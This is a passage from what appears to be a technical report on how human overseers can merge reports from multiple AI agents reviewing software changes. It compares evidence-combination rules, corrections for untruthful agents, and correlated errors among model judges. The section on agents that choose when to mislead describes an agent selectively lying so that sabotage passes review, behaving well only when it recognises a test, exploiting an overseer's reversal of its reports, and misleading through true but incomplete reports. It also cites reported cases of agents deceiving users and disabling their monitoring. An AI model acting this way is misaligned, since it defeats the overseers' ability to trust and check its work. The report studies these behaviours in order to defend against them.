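From the same reports, Dempster's rule gives "faulty" the most belief of any single answer, while PCR5 gives the most to "safe". The results differ because the rules treat agent 1's mass of 0.6 on {S}, which is involved in every contradiction, differently. Dempster's rule deletes the products of contradictory masses, leaving only 0.18 on {S} before rescaling. PCR5 returns 0.254 of the disputed 0.42 to {S}, because agent 1 put more mass on {S} than agent 2 put on either of the sets that contradict it.

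Neither ranking is robust. If the overseer lowers trust in agent 2 from 1 to 0.9, Dempster's rule also puts "safe" slightly ahead. Under PCR5, "faulty" still has the higher plausibility, 0.57 against 0.55 for "safe".

The answer to the broader question of whether anything is wrong with the change depends less on the rule. Under all seven rules, "something is wrong" gets more belief than "safe", though the margin shrinks from 0.17 under Dempster's rule to 0.01 under PCR5. An overseer could run two or three rules side by side to see whether the ranking of answers depends on the choice of rule. If the rankings differ, the overseer should treat the question as open.

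### What changes as more reports arrive

With more than two agents, the rules differ in ways that an overseer would notice.

| Rule | Can the order of reports matter? | Does a report of total ignorance change the result? | Two independent reports of 0.6 on "safe", the rest on ignorance | Does the result show disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | No | No | 0.84 | No |
| Smets | No | No | 0.84 | Yes, on the empty set |
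| Yager | Yes | No | 0.84 | Mixed with ignorance |
| Dubois–Prade | Yes | No | 0.84 | Partly, on unions |
| PCR5 | Yes | No | 0.84 | No |
| Average | Not if averaged all at once | Yes | 0.60 | No |
| Murphy | Not if averaged all at once | Yes | 0.84 | No |

Order dependence is the easiest property to overlook, because the order of two reports doesn't change the result under any of these rules. Suppose three agents report one after another, and the system merges each report into the running result with Yager's rule. Two agents assign 0.8 to "safe" and one assigns 0.8 to "faulty". Each assigns the remaining 0.2 to ignorance.

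| Order of arrival | Safe | Faulty | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, faulty | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Safe, faulty, safe | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

In the first order, the two "safe" reports build up a belief of 0.96, and the contradicting report then turns most of it into ignorance. In the second, the contradicting report comes early, and the last report moves most of the resulting ignorance to "safe". An agent that can choose when to report could exploit this dependence on order.

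Smarandache and Dezert describe a remedy in which the system stores the unresolved products, combines each new report with them, and redistributes the conflict only at the end. For Yager's rule, this gives the top row in any order. PCR5 is harder to fix because its shares depend on the mass each agent originally gave. With PCR5, the same three reports give a belief in "safe" of 0.61 or 0.75 depending on the order, and 0.55 if the system keeps all three and merges them all at once. Smarandache and Dezert offer a shortcut for PCR5, but note that its result depends on the order chosen.

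Dezert and Tchamova (2023), in *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy*, prove by counterexample that the results of a new rule for guiding therapy depend on the order of merging, contrary to its inventors' claim. They conclude that this casts doubt on the rule's use for treatment decisions. The same doubt would apply to PCR5, Dezert's preferred rule, in any system that merges reports one at a time.

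A report of total ignorance should change nothing, which is one of Smarandache and Dezert's three requirements for a good rule. They show that an earlier proposal, which shares K in proportion to each set's average mass, fails this requirement. In their example, adding a third source with no information lowers the belief in one answer from 0.512 to 0.481. Plain averaging fails more badly. If a third agent that has not looked at the software change joins the two reviewers, the average mass on {S} falls from 0.30 to 0.20. An overseer who averages should therefore leave out agents that have nothing to report.

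Whether agreement strengthens belief depends on the reports as well as the rule. If the two identical reports from the earlier example, with 0.72 on "safe", 0.18 on "not safe" and 0.10 on ignorance, come from independent agents, Dempster's rule raises the belief in "safe" to 0.89. Yager's rule lowers it to 0.66 and raises ignorance to 0.27, leaving the overseer less sure than after one report, because it moves the conflict between the reports (K = 0.26) to ignorance. Martin calls such conflict between a report and its copy auto-conflict.

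PCR5 can also give a larger share of the conflict to one weak report than to two stronger reports that agree, because it multiplies the masses of agreeing sources. In an example from Smarandache and Dezert, one source puts 0.2 on A while two others put 0.3 and 0.4 on B. PCR5 divides the contradictory product of 0.024 in proportion to 0.2 for A and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B, so A gets 0.015 and B gets 0.009. Martin presents a variant, PCR6, that divides the product in proportion to each source's own mass, which would give B seven ninths of it.

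The effect grows with the number of agents. The next table shows the results of merging ten reports at once in two cases. In the first, nine agents put 0.8 on "safe" and one puts 0.8 on "faulty", and each leaves its remaining 0.2 on ignorance. The second is the earlier veto case, in which nine agents put 0.5 on "malicious" and a tenth puts all its mass on {S, F}.

| Rule | First case: belief in "safe" | Second case: belief in "malicious" |
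|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1.00 | 0 |
| Smets, Yager, Dubois–Prade | 0.20 | 0 |
| PCR5 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| PCR6 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Murphy | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Under PCR5, the lone dissenter in the first case wins, with a belief of 0.64 in "faulty". Yager's rule also lets a single agent block the other nine, but the result is ignorance. In the second case, 0.998 of the mass ends up on the whole frame and "malicious" stays fully plausible, which would at least prompt an investigation. Murphy's rule overrides the veto almost completely. It would also override a lone agent that had found a real fault, so it is a poor choice when one agent may have looked at something the others missed.

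### Keeping the disagreement visible

Suppose one agent is certain that a change is safe and another is certain that it is faulty. Dempster's rule gives no answer, because K is 1. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* criticizes the rule for such cases and recommends one that here puts all the mass on the union of the two answers, as Dubois and Prade's rule does. Yager's rule returns total ignorance. PCR5 and the plain average both give 0.5 to each answer and nothing to ignorance, the same result as if both agents had reported even odds. These two rules therefore bring back the ambiguous 50% that belief functions were supposed to avoid.

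Smets's rule is the only one of the seven that reports the conflict separately, as mass on the empty set. No later report can remove that mass, and *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination of belief functions* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) points out that it tends to 1 after many combinations. The overseer can then no longer tell a real problem from the effect of merging many reports.

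A more recent proposal from Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2023), in *Describing and Quantifying Contradiction between Pieces of Evidence via Belnap Dunn Logic*, attaches contradictions to particular statements. In the logic they use, the available information may support a statement, contradict it, do both or do neither. The logician Michael Dunn attached a number to each of these four possibilities. For the statement "the change is safe", the products from the two reviews divide up as follows:

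- evidence only for it: 0.18
- evidence only against it: 0.28
- evidence on both sides: 0.42
- no evidence either way: 0.12

These numbers are Smets's masses grouped around one question. An overseer deciding whether to approve or block a change gets most of what the full table contains, with mixed evidence separated from missing evidence. The third number can still grow as reports accumulate, so the overseer would also need to see how many agents contributed.

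### Does Dempster's rule need replacing?

Rolf Haenni answered critics of Dempster's rule by proposing to correct the inputs and keep the rule. Milan Daniel reaches much the same view, although he had designed an alternative rule himself. In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, he argues that if the sources are independent and reliable, the rule's result is correct even when it looks odd, and rejecting it is a misunderstanding. He adds that if the sources don't meet those conditions, low conflict does not make the result trustworthy.

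Daniel adds that a source may judge well but express its judgement badly in masses. Suppose Zadeh's two doctors had meant to leave 0.10 and 0.14 on ignorance, and one had also meant to put a little mass on a set of two diseases. Dempster's rule would then give 0.55 and 0.35 to their main diagnoses, which few people would find strange. A language model that has to turn a written review into numbers could easily make the same mistake, and a new combination rule would not correct it.

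Dezert, Smarandache and Tchamova reject Dempster's rule itself. In their paper on proportional redistribution, Smarandache and Dezert argue that the conditions under which its defenders call it correct "are rarely satisfied in common real applications". In their example, a tracking system has become certain that a vehicle is a truck. If the next thousand scans indicate a car, Dempster's rule still returns "truck" with certainty. Under PCR5, their redistribution rule, one scan with 0.9 on "car" lowers "truck" from 1 to 0.57, and a second with 0.6 on "car" raises "car" to 0.52, ahead of "truck".

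A system that cannot recover from an error is dangerous, as they say, but PCR5 recovers because it uses only the current masses and keeps no record of how much evidence produced them. The belief in "truck" would fall just as far if a thousand earlier scans had supported it. A defender of Dempster's rule would add that the system should never have become certain.

Another objection concerns base rates. *Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* argues that the two rules are compatible only when every source puts all its mass on single answers and the prior, the starting opinion, is either uniform or represents complete ignorance. Suppose 90% of past changes were safe, and two agents that have found nothing new both report 0.9 for "safe". Dempster's rule gives 0.99, but the right figure is still 0.9 because both agents have only repeated the base rate. The example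 misuses the rule, which requires independent reports, but this mistake is easy to make. To avoid it, each agent should report only what its own evidence adds, and the overseer should take the base rate into account once.

Replacing Dempster's rule and lowering trust in a source can give similar results. In the earlier example from Tchamova and Dezert, Doctor 1's report excluded disease C, and Doctor 2's opinion had no effect under Dempster's rule. PCR5 gives C a belief of 0.02 when Doctor 2 supports it mildly and 0.56 when the support is strong. Keeping Dempster's rule but lowering trust in Doctor 1 to 0.9 gives 0.01 and 0.47 in the same two cases.

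Discounting differs from PCR5 mainly in that it expresses its assumption as a number, which the overseer can compare with the agent's record and change. PCR5 has no such number, which is convenient when nobody knows how reliable the agents are. Daniel himself allows for alternative rules in that situation. He recommends averaging when sources are highly dependent, and considers the choice "quite questionable" when sources are only partly reliable and nobody knows how dependent they are. Overseers of AI agents will often face this last case.

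Smarandache and Dezert concede that every rule, including their own, is "more or less ad-hoc". Pichon and Denœux think it reasonable to prefer a rule with a formal justification, but accept that less principled rules may work well on some problems. Dubois and Prade argued earlier that artificial intelligence needs some flexibility, because it tries to imitate human reasoning as well as follow formal arguments.

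On balance, the case for correcting the inputs is stronger, because each replacement rule assumes a particular cause of conflict and applies that assumption to every conflict. Martin advises finding the cause first and then choosing a rule to match. For example, Smets's rule suits cases where the correct answer is missing from the options considered, and an average or another idempotent rule suits sources that share evidence. If the sources were describing different things, Martin holds that their reports should not be combined. This applies to two agents that reviewed different versions of a software change, and the overseer should send one of them back to review the right version.

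The consequences of a mistake also matter. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, compare two cars with identical sensors. A fully autonomous car should stop at the slightest evidence of danger, even if other evidence contradicts it. A car that only assists its driver should sound a warning only when uncontradicted evidence makes danger fairly certain, since constant alarms would distract the driver. Their model lets the user set how strict a standard the evidence must meet, so the same evidence can produce different degrees of belief. Likewise, an overseer could hold back a change to a payment system after a single disputed report of malice, but require uncontradicted evidence before holding back a change to a help page.

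## How can an overseer allow for an unreliable or untruthful agent?

Discounting suits an agent that may know nothing about the question, but not one that knows the answer and reports the opposite, because such a report is evidence against its own claim. *Information correction and fusion using belief functions* (Pichon, 2019) illustrates the difference with two watches. A broken watch gives its owner no information about the time. A watch that nobody has reset for winter time is always wrong, but an owner who knows this can work out the right time from it.

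### Relevance and truthfulness

Pichon, Dubois and Denœux (2012), in *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion*, give a source two separate properties. It is relevant if it has useful information about the question, and truthful if it reports what it knows. When an agent reports that the answer is in a set A, the overseer does one of three things:

- If the agent is not relevant, replace A with the whole frame.
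- If it is relevant and truthful, keep A.
- If it is relevant but untruthful, replace A with "not A".

Usually the overseer has only probabilities for these cases. Let r be the probability that the agent is relevant, and t the probability that it is truthful if relevant. The corrected report is:

m′(A) = r × t × m(A) + r × (1 − t) × m(not A), with a further 1 − r added to the whole frame

Suppose an agent reports flatly that a software change is harmful, with r = 0.9 and t = 0.8. The mass on "harmful" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the mass on "not harmful" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 is ignorance. The next table compares this with plain discounting and with lower values of t.

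| Treatment of the report "harmful" | Harmful | Not harmful | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discounting, trust 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Relevant 0.9, truthful 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Relevant 0.9, truthful 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Relevant 0.9, truthful 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Plain discounting puts nothing on "not harmful", whereas in the last row the overseer mostly believes the opposite of what the agent reported.

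If only 1% of changes are harmful, combining that base rate with the corrected report gives a probability of about 3% that this change is harmful, so the 0.72 is not that probability.

The third row shows a weakness of the model. An agent whose reports are as likely to be false as true gives the overseer no information, yet its corrected report looks like strong evidence on both sides. Merging that report with others distorts the result. If another agent puts 0.6 on "harmful" and 0.4 on ignorance, adding the worthless report narrows the interval for "harmful" from 0.6–1 to 0.70–0.75. When t is close to one half, the overseer should leave the report out.

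When there are more than two possible answers, "not A" can be a set of answers. For the software change, the opposite of "safe" is {F, M}, and the opposite of "not malicious" is {M}. The formula fails when an agent admits ignorance by putting mass on the whole frame, because the opposite of the whole frame is the empty set. A simple fix is to leave that mass on the frame.

### What the overseer assumes about two agents

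The same approach covers pairs of agents. Suppose one agent reports "not malicious" and another reports "something is wrong". The conclusion depends on what the overseer assumes about them:

| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both are relevant and truthful | {F} |
| Both are relevant, at least one is truthful | {S, F, M} |
| Both are relevant, exactly one is truthful | {S, M} |
| Only one is relevant, and it is truthful | a weighted average of the two reports |

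Dempster's rule makes the assumption in the top row. If exactly one agent is truthful, the overseer can exclude only an ordinary fault, because an ordinary fault would make both reports true. The last row gives averaging a justification it otherwise lacks, by treating each agent's weight as the probability that the agent is the relevant one.

An overseer who has a separate r and t for each agent can correct the reports one at a time. Pichon proves in *Equivalence of Correction and Fusion Schemes Under Meta-Independence of Sources* that merging the corrected reports with Smets's rule then gives the same result as treating all the agents together. The proof assumes that each agent's relevance and truthfulness are independent of the other agents', which may not be true of agents built on the same model.

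### Sources that are wrong about some answers

In this model, an untruthful source reports the opposite of what it knows about every answer. Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, call this a crude and rather strong assumption. They also note that a source can be untruthful without meaning to deceive, and suggest "biased" as a less loaded word.

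In their example, a witness called Jane tells the police that a murderer had a beard. Of the four suspects, Eloy and Conrad have beards, while Linus and Aeneas do not. But all four have grown or shaved off a beard since Jane last saw them, so she means Linus and Aeneas, and the police should reverse her testimony. If only Conrad and Linus had changed, she would mean Eloy and Linus, and the police would reverse her testimony only for Conrad and Linus. A software agent could make the same kind of mistake by reading one test tool's "pass" code as a failure while reading every other tool correctly.

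A source may also err only when it rules answers out. For example, an agent that has never learned to recognise sabotage might rule out malice too readily, even though its reports of ordinary faults are sound.

### Trust that depends on the true answer

*Contextual discounting* handles this last case by giving each possible true answer its own degree of trust. Mercier, Quost and Denœux (2006), in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework using contextual discounting*, compare it to knowing that a physician diagnoses some diseases better than others. For each answer x with trust tₓ, the overseer takes every set that excludes x and moves a share 1 − tₓ of its mass to the same set with x added. The plausibility of x becomes:

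Pl′(x) = 1 − tₓ × (1 − Pl(x))

In their example, a sensor assigns a mass of 0.5 to "airplane" and 0.5 to "rocket". Trust in the sensor is 0.6 if the target is an airplane and 1 otherwise. The mass on "rocket" falls to 0.3, and the other 0.2 moves to "airplane or rocket", because the sensor may have mistaken an airplane for a rocket. The mass on "airplane" stays at 0.5.

Suppose agent 1 from the software example is good at finding bugs but poor at spotting sabotage. The overseer sets trust at 1 if the change is safe, 0.9 if it is faulty and 0.4 if it is malicious.

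| Set of answers | Agent 1's report | After contextual discounting |
|---|---|---|
| {S} | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| {S, F} | 0.2 | 0.104 |
| {S, M} | 0 | 0.324 |
| {S, F, M} | 0.2 | 0.356 |

The plausibility of malice rises from 0.20 to 0.68, while that of a fault rises only from 0.40 to 0.46. Plain discounting cannot separate the two because it has a single trust value.

Here is what happens when the overseer merges agent 1's report with agent 2's under Dempster's rule, treating agent 1 in four different ways:

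| Treatment of agent 1 | Safe | Faulty | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Plain discounting, trust 0.8 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.27 |
| Relevant 0.9, truthful 0.8 | 0.19 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Contextual discounting | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.50 |

An ordinary fault is the best-supported answer throughout, but contextual discounting makes malice a serious possibility. Much of agent 1's evidence now supports only "safe or malicious", and combining this with agent 2's "something is wrong" gives malice a belief of 0.09. Neither agent found any sign of sabotage, so the overseer should treat the 0.09 as a reason to look for sabotage, not as a finding that it occurred.

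### Estimating trust from past cases

These methods need trust values, which usually come from past cases whose answers are now known. Mercier and colleagues choose the values that minimise the squared error between the corrected plausibilities and the truth, counting the right answer as 1 and the others as 0. They try this on four targets and two sensors. For the first sensor, the best fit is a trust of 0.76 if the target is an airplane and 1 otherwise. They warn that four cases are too few to interpret.

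The fitted values also depend on which sources the overseer plans to merge. When Mercier and colleagues fit both sensors together, trust in the first sensor for airplanes drops to 0.55, and trust in the second sensor for helicopters drops from 1 to 0. Values fitted to one team of agents may therefore be wrong for another.

Twenty cases still give only a rough estimate of t. Suppose an agent knew the answer in all 20 and reported it truthfully in 16. The estimate of t is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.94. With r = 0.9, a report of "harmful" then puts between 0.51 and 0.85 on "harmful", and from 0.39 down to 0.05 on "not harmful". Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty, since an agent that is truthful 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no false reports in 20 cases.

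Contextual discounting needs more data, because it splits the cases by their true answer. If only one of the 20 changes was malicious, the trust value for malice is estimated from that one case. *Classifier fusion with contextual reliability evaluation* describes a related method that estimates a classifier's reliability for each new object from the most similar known objects. This could help an overseer whose agent is good with some kinds of code and bad with others, but each estimate would use only a few of the 20 cases.

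A record of right and wrong answers also can't separate relevance from truthfulness. Pichon and colleagues object to an earlier estimation method because it assumes that a source is right only when it is relevant, although an irrelevant source can be right by luck. If an irrelevant agent guesses between two answers, its share of correct reports is:

r × t + (1 − r) / 2

An agent with r = 0.9 and t = 0.8 is right 77% of the time, and so is an always truthful agent with r = 0.54. But a report of "harmful" from the first agent puts a mass of 0.18 on "not harmful", while the same report from the second puts no mass there and leaves 0.46 on ignorance. To tell the two agents apart, the overseer would have to check whether the agent had found the right answer before it reported the wrong one, perhaps by reading its working notes.

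When there are no past cases, Pichon suggests first assuming that every source is reliable, then relaxing that assumption one source at a time until the merged reports are consistent. He measures consistency by the highest plausibility of any single answer. In a nuclear safety project, ten organisations estimated a quantity for a power plant. Consistency was 0.19 if all ten were reliable, 0.81 if nine were, and 1 if eight were. The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which sources are wrong, but it favours the majority, so it could set aside the one agent that found the sabotage.

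### Agents that choose when to mislead

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had given its user a false account of what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One false report does not show that an agent lies strategically. But if an agent does choose when to mislead, it has no fixed rate of truthfulness for the overseer to estimate.

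Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 changes, ten of which contain sabotage. To get the sabotage through, it reports that those ten are safe, and it reports truthfully on the other 990. Its reports are 99% truthful, but every report on a malicious change is false. If the overseer checks 20 cases at random, there is an 82% chance that it will miss all ten and the agent's record will look perfect.

The overseer could add test cases with known sabotage, but an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. This is a practical concern with current models. OpenAI measures how often its models reason about how they will be graded or monitored, and Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. Such suspicion weakens the case for using a model's test record to predict its behaviour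 in real work, though it doesn't prove that the model would act differently there.

Reversing the reports of a suspected liar is also risky. If the agent learns that the overseer has set t at 0.2, it can truthfully report a malicious change as "harmful" and expect the overseer to believe the opposite. Reversal suits a stable mistake, like the watch on summer time, because nobody changes the error in response to the reversal. Discounting is safer against an agent that may adapt, because at worst the overseer ignores a useful report.

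Contextual discounting is a more selective defence. The overseer can set its trust in the agent to 0 for the case where the change is malicious, so that nothing the agent reports can lower the plausibility of malice. The agent's evidence about ordinary faults still counts. If the agent might also falsely accuse other agents, for instance to block their work, the overseer has to set trust to 0 for safe changes as well. The agent's reports then can't help distinguish safe changes from malicious ones, so the overseer needs another source of evidence for that.

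An agent can also mislead without making a false statement. *All the truth?*, a philosophical study of testimony, uses a fictional criminal case to show how true and honest testimony can mislead people who misjudge its relevance, which also gives deceivers many opportunities. For example, an agent might correctly report that every test passed but omit that no test covered the payment code. The overseer, or the software that turns reports into masses, would then be wrong to count this report as support for "safe". Correcting for truthfulness would not help, because the report is true.

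For a change that could do serious damage, the overseer should look for evidence that the agent does not control. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 catalogue, lists 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their task and acted deceptively. None of those agents effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so checking a report against the log may reveal more than the agent's past record does.

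## Do AI agents make independent errors, and can aggregation correct for it?

An overseer who doubts one agent's report can ask other agents to check it. Their agreement is strong evidence only if their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another agent more likely to make the same mistake. Current AI models' errors are not independent. The models often choose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models tend to have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common. A better voting rule can stop many copies of one weak model from outvoting the rest, but it cannot correct a mistake that every agent makes.

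### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, HELM, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, two models that chose at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the actual models agreed 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce agreement 13% of the time, but the actual models agreed 42% of the time. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors were also strongly correlated.

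Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on mistakes, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On HELM, a shared company adds about 2 percentage points to a pair's rate of agreement on mistakes. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rises from 60% to about 74%. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company adds 7 points, a shared architecture adds 8, and high accuracy in both models adds 5.

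Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An agent that reviews another agent's software change can miss faults in the same way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity, CAPA, that allows for accuracy:

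CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with n options, it is:

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.147/0.347 = 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

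Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the cause is still unclear. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

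### How many votes is a panel worth?

An overseer can summarize these correlations with the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as the correlated group.

Suppose k agents have the same error rate. For each question, record 1 for an agent that is wrong and 0 for one that is right. Each agent's record has the same variance, v, and any two agents' records have correlation ρ. The share of agents that are wrong is the average of these k numbers. Its variance is the sum of k variances and k × (k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ × v, divided by k²:

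variance of the average = [k × v + k × (k − 1) × ρ × v] / k² = (v / k) × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

For n independent agents, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

A group of k agents counts as k independent votes when their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one when their errors are perfectly correlated. If the correlation between agents is ρ, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ as k grows, so adding more agents of the same kind soon stops helping. Correlation varies between pairs of real agents, so researchers use the average across pairs.

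In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, to a panel of nine models from seven families acting as judges. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. A panel of five was worth 1.96 on average, and a panel of similar judges could not exceed about 2.6, however large it was. Dempster's rule assumes that reports are independent, so it would treat the nine judgments as nine independent votes.

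All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on less than one pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of these. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity still carried some information.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two AI responses.

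| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, since Kohli used the same questions to determine which judge was best. An overseer without an answer key wouldn't know which judge to pick.

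Choosing models from different companies helped little. On the first task, pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered them, to 1.94.

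Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tested several panels on 400 RewardBench questions:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
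| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet together they have only 1.41 effective votes. They are still the most accurate panel in the table because each makes few mistakes. Effective votes measure how much a panel gains from combining its members, so an overseer should not use them to rank panels by accuracy. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

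Correlated votes can also mislead an overseer about which of two systems is better. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference when they treated each vote as separate evidence, but not when they treated each question as one piece of evidence.

### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the estimate for the nine models. The human estimate is probably too high. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from everyone who had answered a question, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Kohli also treated the same group's majority answer as correct, so errors shared by the majority weren't counted. Even so, the ten labels were equivalent to far fewer than ten independent votes, because a confusing question misleads many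 people at once.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three sets of sentence questions with a larger panel of 32 judges. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, the panel was worth only about two votes. They also compared the panel with the full spread of human opinion on each question, such as 60% of people choosing one answer, 30% another and 10% the third. On the three tasks, the panel matched this spread as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. They projected that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

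Li and colleagues improved small panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing one or two of the top six with judges that ranked 15th or lower. This made the panels 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong judges they removed had mostly duplicated one another. However, finding good replacements required an answer key.

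### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Agents can fail together because a question is hard for everyone or because they share a gap in their knowledge. The difference matters to an overseer because a person or a different kind of test may reveal what the agents missed if they share a gap, but not if the question is hard for everyone.

Kohli's results suggest that the judges make the same errors mostly because they share gaps, rather than because some questions are difficult. He measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question. On the first task, it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting, or 14% when the questions were divided more finely. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

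*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives more weight to difficulty as an explanation for shared errors. When three copies of a Claude model interpreted the same teammate's behavior, all three were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 3.5. Across the models, differences in difficulty alone predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as independence would.

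The two findings are compatible because the studies measured difficulty differently, and the second inferred it from the models' own errors. A question that is easy for people but hard for every model is a blind spot by Kohli's measure, but only a difficult question by the second study's. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for how hard each RewardBench question was for the small models, the correlation among the leading models stayed at 0.47, so difficulty for weaker models does not fully explain what the leading models share.

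### Do repetition, debate and diversity help?

The easiest way to get more votes is to run the same agent many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this approach on rough numerical estimates, such as how much of something people use in a year. They collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 open-weight models and averaged them within teams of up to 30 copies of the same model.

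The error of a team of 30 copies was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If the copies' errors had been random around the right answer, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. About 91% of the variation in error came from mistakes that a model repeated each time it answered a question. Averaging can reduce only the remaining 9%, so by the formula above, 30 copies are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent votes.

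Letting the copies discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team of five fell by 93%, while the total gain in accuracy over one agent was 2.1%. Copies that revised their answers alone improved about as much as those that saw one another's answers. An overseer should therefore keep the agents' original reports and not treat agreement after a discussion as additional evidence.

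Mixing models worked somewhat better. A team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. They tested only models with up to 72 billion parameters and turned off extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

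Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help explain why diversity achieves so little. They study *false agreement*, in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)]

The first part is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the effect of correlation. Here are some examples:

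| Error rate of each model | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
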